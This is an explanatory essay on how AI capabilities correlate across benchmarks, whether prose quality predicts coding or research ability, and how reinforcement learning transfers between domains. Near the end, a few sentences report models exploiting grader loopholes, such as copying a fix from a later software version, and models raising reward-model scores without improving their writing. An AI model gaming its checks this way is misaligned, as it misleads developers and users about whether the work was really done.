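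To see how much this matters, researchers can predict each model's scores from its release date, then correlate the prediction errors across benchmarks. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's newer data, the same adjustment reduced the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. This second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the drop of −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true drop could be zero or twice as large.

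All of Krakauer's correlations stayed positive after the adjustment, and neither result shows the reversal seen in the worked example. It seems that the stronger models of a given period are usually stronger in several domains, though less reliably than one would conclude from the pooled figures.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average rank correlation of 0.64 among 19 language and reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for parameter count. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was partly a stand-in for size, and in Ilić and Gignac's data the general factor did correlate with size, at 0.54.

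These adjustments can also go too far. Newer models benefit from better data and training methods, so removing the effect of release date also removes real progress. The adjusted correlation is the right one for comparing models released around the same time, but it isn't the only valid one.

### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer argues that the link between performance in different domains has weakened over time. He divided models into periods and ran a separate component analysis for each, using four tests of general knowledge, school-level and competition mathematics, and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He attributes the decline to developers first all following the same recipe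 of larger networks and more data, then starting to specialise, especially with models that reason at length before answering.

This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, and Krakauer says his data can't confirm a second dimension in the last period. Test ceilings are another possible explanation. Once the best models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them are small and largely noise, so correlations fall even if the models' abilities haven't changed. Zhu's 79%, from 96 entries in July 2026, doesn't suggest that the general factor has collapsed since, although the mixture of release dates inflates that figure.

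Krakauer also claims that, once the general factor is set aside, improving one ability makes another worse. His evidence is that seven of the ten correlations in his five-benchmark data were negative after he removed the first component. Much of this pattern follows from the method, because his first component weights the five tests almost equally. Removing it is therefore close to subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. For five equally weighted tests, the correlations would average about −0.25 whatever the models were like, and he found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, and they include competition mathematics with graduate-level science and primary-school arithmetic with short coding problems.

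### What is left over after the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a 2025 analysis of whether benchmark scores reflect anything besides a general factor and noise. It covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks.

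The second component separated agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal, from mathematics and vision. Tests of office work, computer use and playing a factory-building video game had large positive weights, while two visual benchmarks and Tier 4 of FrontierMath had negative weights. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

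A negative weight here means that Claude models were worse at mathematics than their general level would lead us to expect, not that they were bad at it. The mixture of positive and negative weights isn't a finding in itself, because a second component must have both to be uncorrelated with an all-positive first one. It matters more whether the component is larger than chance would produce, and Epoch AI found it only borderline when compared with random data.

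The analysis by Zeng and Papailiopoulos supports part of the pattern. Four of the five models at one end of their second component are also Claude models, and competition mathematics is at the other end. But agentic web search falls on the mathematics side, so "good at agentic tasks" doesn't accurately describe what the Claude models had in common. Their weakness in mathematics doesn't seem to have lasted, since the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 was made using Claude.

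Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which make it easier to see where a model is relatively strong or weak. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less well elsewhere. The domain scores are a useful correction to the overall score, but the correction is small compared with the differences between strong and weak models.

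### Why do the results disagree?

One large project found much less agreement between domains than the others. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 304 models in Chinese on more than 200,000 questions and tasks, divided into 22 dimensions. The average correlation between dimensions was about 0.26. If every pair of dimensions had that correlation, the first principal component would account for roughly 29% of the variation. Correlations were higher among the professional fields, such as medicine, finance and law, at 0.54 to 0.61.

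| Analysis | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Epoch AI, rank correlations | – | 17 | 0.73 (median) | – |
| Epoch AI, component analysis | – | – | – | about 50% |
| Krakauer, 2023–24 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |
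| Fang and colleagues | 304 | 22 | 0.26 | – |

The choice of benchmarks accounts for some of the spread. Ilić and Gignac's tests were nearly all multiple-choice or short-answer questions in English. Fang and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of a field from reasoning skill, and they included tasks as specific as the order of strokes in a Chinese character. Visual tests can also contribute to the spread. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test that involves completing patterns. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks.

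Correlations between tests also depend on which models are sampled. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models will show high correlations on almost any pair of tests. Specialised models lower the correlations, and Fang and colleagues included some. The agent-specialised models in their sample averaged 74.8 on tool use, compared with 62.4 for commercial general-purpose models. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the specialised models having trained on the exact format that the test required. The gap would matter to a company that needs tools to work, but it isn't much evidence about the models' underlying abilities.

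The shares in the last column are hard to compare. Even if the tests were unrelated, the first component would hold 25% of the variation with four tests and 5% with 22, and small samples raise it further. Factor analysis and component analysis also give somewhat different figures for the same data. Kearns found one factor with 72% of the shared variation in the raw scores, but after a transformation that stretched the scale near its ends, the largest factor had only 41%.

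Fang and colleagues conclude that modern models are "highly specialized rather than generally superior", but their own rankings suggest less specialization than that. They recalculated the overall ranking with different weights, such as putting most of the weight on professional fields or half of it on reasoning and mathematics. The typical model moved by at most 11.4 places, under 4% of the 304-model list. A shift of that size could easily change which model a company buys, but it rarely turns a strong model into a weak one.

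For general-purpose models on the usual text benchmarks, a correlation of about 0.7 is a reasonable starting point, with a lower figure for models of the same age. The evidence is much thinner for domains that few benchmarks cover, such as fiction, and the correlations in the table can't be used to judge how well a model writes it.

### High correlation, large gap

Even a perfect correlation between two domains would not show how models compare with people in either. Suppose that three models score 20, 50 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 12 and 14 in writing. The models rank in the same order in both domains and their scores lie almost on a straight line, so the correlation is 0.997. But if human experts score 60 on both tests, the best model is 30 points ahead of them in mathematics and 46 points behind in writing.

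The value of r doesn't depend on the models' average score or the overall size of the gaps between their scores, because the formula subtracts the average and divides by the spread. If we added 50 points to every writing score, or multiplied the gaps between them by ten, r would still be 0.997.

The example also shows that a weak ability won't necessarily catch up even when its correlation with a strong one is high. On the best-fit line for the three models, each extra point in mathematics comes with less than 0.06 of a point in writing. At that rate, a model would need about 900 in mathematics to reach the experts' 60 in writing, but the mathematics test stops at 100, so progress in writing would have to come from something that changes the relationship between the two scores.

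A strong general factor and a jagged capability profile can exist together because the general factor describes how models differ from each other, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. If every model is much better at mathematics than at writing by human standards, correlations between models' scores won't show that unevenness.

People and models can struggle with different parts of the same task. Haznitrama and colleagues had 11 people and ten models search for tokens hidden in boxes, without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. People had trouble remembering their earlier moves, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see them. The models always had the full history, but several scored close to zero on the harder version when it was presented as images. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the images.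 Across the study's tasks, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse where people did worse. The other eight models showed either no such relationship or the opposite one.

### People and models on four axes

A single capability index cannot correctly rank people against models on both visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people get nearly everything right on puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on the science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

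In late August 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to deal with this. They gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one, and treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. The expected score on a benchmark is

c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, the four a's are how much each ability counts on that benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score from pure guessing. S is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The new version was much better than a single axis at predicting scores left out of the fitting.

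The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most heavily on each.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Where the best models stood in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual and abstract puzzles, including ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
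| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, long coding tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown |

The science axis measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do research, so models' lead over experts there is less impressive than it sounds. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%, but the questions cover the whole field, and no chemist knows all of it. On the legacy axis, people appear to be ahead only because nobody has run those tests on a leading model since 2024.

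The August standings are probably out of date already, given the jumps since then on the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3.

A more serious limitation is that the data is sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so many gaps, very different sets of axes fit the scores equally well. To get a single set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The first assumption is reasonable for most tests, but the second builds in some of the general improvement over time that researchers studying separate abilities might want to test.

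Even then, the ten runs disagreed about where to place people relative to the models. In six, the best models had probably passed the average adult on fluid intelligence. In the other four they had not, but they were close to overtaking every human group on agentic tasks. Both results fit the available scores equally well. The researchers think testing more people would best narrow the uncertainty, especially on agentic tasks, where the human baselines depend on a handful of measurements.

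## Does the quality of a model's writing predict its coding or research?

Someone who reads a chatbot's flat short story may decide that the model can't be near expert level at other hard things, while someone who reads an elegant paragraph may decide that the model that wrote it must reason well. The essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* describes a layperson's version of the second inference, that a model that can solve olympiad problems and write passable metafiction should be able to do anything else.

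Both conclusions assume that the quality of a model's writing reflects its general ability. How closely it does so depends largely on who judges the writing. Ordinary users' votes on models' creative writing agree closely with the models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Trained writers judge the writing much more harshly, but cheap extra training on one author's books can reverse their verdict.

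### Three tests of creative writing

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compares creativity scores for models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. Three of its benchmarks test creative writing, each with a different kind of judge.

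On Chatbot Arena, users submit their own writing requests and vote for the better of two answers. EQ-Bench gives models 32 prompts on topics such as humour and romance, and a Claude model compares the responses in pairs using nine criteria. The Mazur test gives a model a list of characters, objects and motives to work into a short story. Several other models mark the story on about 18 questions, which cover its use of the required elements and its overall quality.

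The table also includes two tests of other creative work. In LiveIdeaBench, a model proposes a research idea based on a single keyword. Hivemind measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same open-ended question differ.

| Test | Judge or measure | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Possible correlation with a coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | Users' votes | 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
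| EQ-Bench creative writing | One model, nine criteria | 0.77 | 0.23 to 1.00 |
| Mazur creative writing | Several models, about 18 questions | 0.47 | −0.15 to 0.91 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Several models, five criteria | 0.18 | −0.45 to 0.73 |
| Hivemind | Difference between repeated answers | −0.59 | −0.96 to 0.01 |

Schapiro and colleagues did not include a coding test, but their figures still limit what one could show. If a writing test correlates with MMLU-Pro at a, and a coding test correlates with it at b, then the correlation between writing and coding must lie within

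a × b ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

The last column uses b = 0.8, close to the average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's July 2026 data. The ranges are limits on the correlation between writing and coding, not estimates of it. If writing and coding had nothing in common except what MMLU-Pro measures, their correlation would be a × b, which is 0.70 for user votes and 0.38 for the Mazur test. So a model that wins users' votes is probably a good coder compared with other models, but a high Mazur score is much weaker evidence of coding ability.

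The 0.87 correlation comes from 40 models of very different ages and sizes, which inflates it. The 0.47 correlation comes from only about 20 models, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.76. The true difference between the two tests could be quite small or very large.

Schapiro and colleagues also checked whether writing scores measure anything besides general ability. They predicted each model's writing score from its MMLU-Pro score, subtracted the prediction, and looked for other tests that correlated with the remainder. The strongest correlations were with the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible: 0.39 for user votes, 0.53 for EQ-Bench and 0.68 for the Mazur test. For a word puzzle with one right answer per question, the correlation with user votes fell from 0.62 to 0.15 after the adjustment. Writing scores therefore seem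 to combine general ability with something more specific to inventive language, and only the general part gives any reason to expect better code.

Schapiro and colleagues use the phrase "jagged creativity" for another result. GPT-5.4 scored highest at naming unrelated nouns, but 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar". The researchers suggest that producing one original answer and producing varied answers are separate abilities in models. They expect the two to go together in people but did not measure this, so their use of "jagged" is looser than a definition based on a human baseline.

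For research, the most relevant figure is the 0.18 for scientific ideas, but it is uncertain because it comes from only about 22 models. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.26 to 0.56. By the formula used earlier, the 0.87 and the 0.18 together are consistent with any correlation between popular writing and scientific ideas from −0.33 to 0.64. The test also covers only a very small part of research, since models propose an idea from one keyword and other models grade it.

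### What do the judges reward?

User votes may track general ability so closely because ordinary readers value clarity and organisation. These help with most language tasks, so they plausibly improve as models get better in general. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked lay judges and trained creative writers to explain why they preferred one passage to another. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery.

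Automated judges don't always agree with human readers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, each with one story that had clearly more upvotes. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Small models trained on tens of thousands of similar pairs reached 78%.

The judges did worse on stories written by AI. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used one of their trained judges to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Human readers chose the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41%, a modest gap for the two extremes of 64 stories. The best off-the-shelf judge did no better than chance.

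Newer judges may well be better. But noise in the marking lowers correlations, so some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.47 may come from the Mazur test's judges. Their marks can't be pure noise, because the noun-naming task predicted the remainder so well.

The Mazur test may also measure something other than literary quality. A rough clustering of 27 benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, based on how similarly models perform on each pair, groups it with a test of short factual questions and a test of web research. The grouping is fragile because many pairs of tests had few models with scores on both. It is plausible, though, because writing a story with a long list of required elements takes careful attention to detail.

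### Does polished prose show good reasoning?

When people write papers, sophisticated prose is some evidence of good research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and measured the complexity of their writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among recent papers with no sign of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among papers that an AI probably helped to write. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

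Complex prose isn't necessarily good prose, and the preprints date from before July 2024. The reversal means only that readers can no longer treat sophisticated language as a sign of an author's care, not that AI-assisted papers are bad. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship.

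AI help doesn't always make prose easier to read. *Easy is Overrated* reports that a task force at the journal *Organization Science* found that the reading-ease scores of submissions fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Over the same period, the share of submissions with minimal AI use fell from nearly 100% to about 30%.

A person usually needs years of practice, and some command of the subject, to write fluently about science. A language model becomes fluent in pre-training, before the reinforcement learning that accounts for much of its skill in mathematics and coding. Almost every model is now fluent, so fluency is weak evidence of how well a model reasons. It can even mislead readers, as when GPT-4 made consultants' wrong recommendations more persuasive in the Boston Consulting Group study.

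### Does dull prose show a lack of ability?

Inferring low ability from bad prose has a different weakness, because a chatbot's usual style depends heavily on its post-training. The writer known as Gwern argues in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that companies train their chatbots to be safe and predictable, so a boring story gives only a lower bound on how well the underlying network could write. Gwern thinks that GPT-3's fiction from June 2020 still reads well, although GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 at programming. ChatGPT also struggled for a time to write poems that didn't rhyme. Some researchers concluded that language models couldn't write poetry, but Gwern attributes the problem mainly to how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

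In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the familiar style might come from training. Raters without much literary experience reward phrases that impress at first glance, so the model learns a few simple tricks and overuses them. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reused a few images such as shadows, echoes and whispers, and often attached abstract nouns to physical objects. Alexander compares this to school composition exams in Kenya, where pupils learned lists of "wow words" to impress the examiner.

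Unlike Gwern, Alexander attributes R1's reliance on crude tricks partly to its size, which he thinks was too small for it to handle subtler patterns. If he is right, bad prose is some evidence of limited ability. But it is a poor guide to ability in other domains, since R1 was known for its mathematics.

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) directly measured how predictable models' fiction is. Sui gave 28 models the opening of a published story, from *The New Yorker* or a set of writing workshops, and compared the surprise of the writer's next sentence with that of a sentence the model generated. The surprise of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A word with a probability of one half scores 1, and a word with a probability of one sixteenth scores 4. The writers' sentences were typically two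 to four times as surprising as the models' sentences.

A model is bound to assign fairly high probability to its own words, so this comparison is biased towards finding a gap. Sui therefore relied mainly on measures that subtract how likely each word would be without the preceding story, and these also showed a gap. The gap was wider in fiction than in other kinds of text. More surprising writing also tended to get higher quality ratings, up to a point.

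The gap was larger in models trained to follow instructions or reason at length than in their base versions, which have had only pre-training. This supports Gwern's explanation, but the base models also had a gap, so post-training can't explain all of it.

### An experiment with trained writers

A lower bound doesn't show that a model can write better. Showing that requires getting better writing out of the model, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did for short passages in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*.

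The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. All of them received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

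In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They left out the original passages they had used to create the writing tasks. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

| Readers | Chose prompted AI for quality | Chose fine-tuned AI for quality | Chose prompted AI for style | Chose fine-tuned AI for style |
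|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted AI follow from the paper's odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is [p / (1 − p)]². The trained writers' ratio for quality was 0.13, so they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon reports somewhat stronger preferences. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterwards.

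Fine-tuning also removed most of the usual signs of AI writing. A leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés no longer explained much of the trained writers' preferences. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel was $81 per author.

Nobody tested whether the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o had become better at programming or science, but there's no obvious reason why training on a novelist's books would have that effect. The fine-tuning probably left the model's reasoning much the same, yet anyone judging that reasoning by the model's prose would have reached very different conclusions before and after.

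The two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning, since the second used only one model and fewer authors. The writers were imitating other people, which may not bring out their best work. General readers agreed very little about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. Chatbot Arena can still produce stable rankings from such readers because it averages many votes.

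### Style and structure

The models in the experiment had few decisions to make about content, because the instructions described what should happen in each passage, based on a passage the original author had already written. Novelists normally have to decide what is worth writing about, much as scientists have to decide what is worth studying.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, gave models more freedom. They reconstructed the premises of 10,272 published short stories and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write a story from each. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. The researchers then trained a classifier on features of plot and structure alone, such as whether the narrator states the theme or how often the story jumps in time. It separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2%, compared with 96.0% when it also had features of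 style. (The score is macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

The AI stories explained their themes too much and had tidy plots with a single thread. The human stories had more morally ambiguous choices and moved around more in time. The differences remained after the researchers edited the stories for style. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes an even narrower pattern in 11,800 stories by one model. In most of them, someone who lives in or returns to a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events.

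So the weakness affects plots as well as word choice. But an unusual plot isn't always better, and post-training may make both plots and sentences less varied. Fine-tuning on good fiction changed the style of the short passages, but Russell and colleagues did not test whether it would also change the structure of the stories.

The newest models can spot these habits. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 almost perfectly identified which of the three biggest AI companies' models had written a text. The reasons such detectors gave for calling a text AI-written matched the known traits of AI writing. However, a model that can recognise these traits may not be able to avoid them, and a text can be recognisably artificial without being bad.

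### Lambert's two explanations

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, has offered two explanations for weak AI writing, and they have different implications for other domains.

In *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert attributes the mediocrity of AI writing mostly to incentives. Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is the hardest of these to measure. They also train models for the average user, which suppresses quirks, and discourage strong opinions. Above all, there is little money in literary writing. Lambert says that no developer is willing to sacrifice mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, and that OpenAI quickly withdrew GPT-4.5, which wrote a little better than its other models, because it was slow and expensive. He thinks a company could train a model that writes much better by redesigning post-training, but he doesn't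 expect it to match the best human writers within a few years.

If this is right, weak prose mainly reflects what companies choose to train. It doesn't imply that a model is weak at coding, which companies train very hard.

In *I wrote an AI textbook*, Lambert describes using models to help with a technical book in 2026. He had expected explanatory writing to improve along with general intelligence, and was surprised that it had barely done so. The models found tiny errors across a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages and sometimes produced an excellent sentence, but when he asked for a whole chapter, the result was poorly organised and contained random conceptual mistakes. He estimates that AI can save only 10–20% of the effort of writing such a book. Romero had already described a plateau in *Why AI Isn't Getting Better at Writing* (April 2025).

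Lambert calls this a "surprising lack of generalization" and thinks it should alarm anyone who expects models to solve grand scientific problems on their own. He doubts that a model can make broad discoveries without human guidance if it can't organise and explain what scientists already know.

Both explanations may be partly true. Companies may have neglected writing, and the skills they did train may also have failed to carry over to it. If neglect is the only problem, a company could expect to get good research by training for it directly. But if training on checkable problems doesn't teach a model to organise a large body of material, the same weakness should appear in any long project without a clear test of success.

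Lambert is one expert writing one book, and he admits that most people don't get the best from the models. When someone asks for a poem, a model typically plans briefly and then writes it in one pass, without the drafting and revising it would do for a hard coding problem. Some of the weakness may therefore come from models putting too little effort into writing, which a better harness could correct.

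He published the essay on the day Anthropic announced that Claude had made some progress on the Riemann hypothesis. He predicted that until models could write well, their science would look more like "low-hanging fruit" and links between distant fields than revolutionary insight. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove the hypothesis, which was not low-hanging fruit. This counts against the prediction as he worded it, but less against his main argument, because he had already said that models excel wherever someone can check the answer, and a proof is the clearest example.

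### The argument from taste

The best argument for treating weak prose as a warning about research ability is that both writing and research require judgment. *The Future of Taste*, an essay from the time of GPT-4.5, defines taste as an opinionated vision of what something should be, plus the judgment and conviction to pursue a new direction before there is evidence that it will work. A writer needs taste to choose a subject and decide what to leave out. A researcher needs it to choose a question, notice which odd result matters and know when to give up. Neither has an automatic check that immediately shows whether they chose well. The essay therefore treats mediocre writing as a sign of "a larger deficit" that would also affect research.

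Mollick's experience with the Auden course fits this view, since Fable 5.2 fixed the course's problems only after he pointed them out. A researcher with the same weakness would carry out experiments very well but often choose the wrong ones.

The argument is weakest in assuming that taste is one ability. In people, taste seems to be at least partly specific to each field, since plenty of excellent scientists write dull prose and few good novelists could pick a promising experiment in chemistry. Research also gets feedback, even if it comes late, when an experiment works or fails and when other scientists build on a result or ignore it. Developers could in principle train models on these signals, although collecting them is slow and expensive. The only comparable feedback on fiction comes from readers, who disagree with one another.

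The essay reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at criticising a draft than at writing one, and Lambert found the same with newer Claude models. A model with good critical judgment could write many versions and keep the best. The same method would help in research if the model could also tell good ideas from bad ones. The chance-level result in LitBench is a reason for caution, at least about the model judges of 2025.

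On balance, weak prose is a poor reason to doubt that a model can fix a bug or prove a theorem, and direct tests of those abilities are easy to find. It is a somewhat better reason to be careful about letting a model choose its own research questions, but testing the model's choice of questions would be much better than judging it by its writing.

### Which experiments could settle the question?

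The most informative experiment would train a model to write better and measure its coding and research before and after. Researchers could do this by extending the fine-tuning experiment to long non-fiction and having experts compare the results blind. If the model also chose better research questions, the case for shared judgment would be much stronger. An improvement in writing alone would support Lambert's first explanation.

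A second experiment could have models and trained writers write some pieces from a detailed outline and others with a free choice of subject and structure. If fine-tuned models beat the writers with an outline but lost without one, their remaining weakness would be deciding what to write, the part of writing most like choosing a research problem.

Correlations alone will probably not be enough to show whether writing quality predicts coding or research ability. Schapiro and colleagues calculate that a comparison of 20 to 22 models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more, and far fewer than 20 models are at the frontier at any one time. Adding older models would bring back the problem that newer models are better at almost everything.

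## Why does training in one domain help some domains and not others?

Training experiments can show whether improving one ability also improves another, which correlations can't. Researchers train a model on one domain and test it on others, usually on a small scale. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training in mathematics often improved coding, but helped much less with logic puzzles, unfamiliar software environments and open-ended conversation. These differences are partly due to what the models had learned before the experiments began.

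### A puzzle model with a hole in its training

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) uses a very small language model to show how a gap in the data becomes a gap in ability. He trained the model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, solved them with a conventional algorithm, and wrote each board and its solution as a string of symbols. The model learned to predict the next symbol, and therefore the next move.

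The model played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

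Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained no such starting board. Every solution in that data still passed through nearly solved positions, so the model trained on the last move a million times, but only at the end of a long game. People learn the puzzle by starting with easy boards and moving to harder ones, so they would not expect this gap in the model's training.

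Bhatia's model was trained only by imitation, on a single puzzle. A chatbot's training data covers far more situations, so such gaps are rarer but harder to find.

### How the task reaches the model

Some weaknesses come from the form in which a model receives its input. Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. "Strawberry" might arrive as three numbers, none of which shows how many r's its token contains, so to count them the model must have learned the spelling of each token in training.

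Models have similar trouble with images. The policy researcher Helen Toner recalls in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Models also struggle with long multiplication, which requires a person to carry digits and hold partial products for later. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* attributes the models' difficulty to these "long-range dependencies". A model is unlikely to have seen any particular large multiplication before, so recognising patterns doesn't help much.

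A calculator solves the multiplication problem without any training. Similarly, a harness that kept the model's reasoning removed most of its apparent weakness on ARC-AGI-3. Failures that a tool or harness can fix are therefore poor evidence about a model's other abilities.

### How reinforcement learning works on verifiable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a task and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI developers and at the companies that sell them training tasks, give the example of a software project with a failing test. The model edits the code, and the grader runs the tests to check whether they pass.

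Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage,

A = (r − r̄) / s

where r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the average score of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive A more probable and the others less probable. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct, so they score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

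But if all the attempts fail, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best where pre-training has already given the model some skill, as it has in mathematics and coding.

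Those two domains also have strict graders that are inexpensive to run. A program can compare a number with the correct answer, and Lean can check every step of a proof. Software tests are less reliable. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, while a correct one can fail because of its formatting. Models also exploit loopholes, such as copying the fix from a later version of a software project. Developers can close such a loophole once they find it.

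Fiction has no correct answer for a grader to check a story against. Developers can instead score stories with a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences. But readers disagree about quality, and the model being trained may learn to raise its score without writing better.

Reinforcement learning has mainly trained models to reason at length before answering, which helps more in some domains than in others. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning switched off and on. With reasoning on, its score rose from 20.9 to 67.3 on a 2025 mathematics exam, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing. The model checked its work and abandoned bad approaches in mathematics, but mostly planned when writing.

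Liu and colleagues then trained the model to criticise and revise its drafts, and its WritingBench score rose to 83.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without their specially written examples of revision, had already raised it to 78.4. So writing improves with training, and some flaws, such as repetition and wrong citations, are fairly easy to check for. But an AI judge supplied the rewards and AI also grades WritingBench, so some of the improvement may reflect what AI judges score highly rather than better writing.

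### What developers pay for

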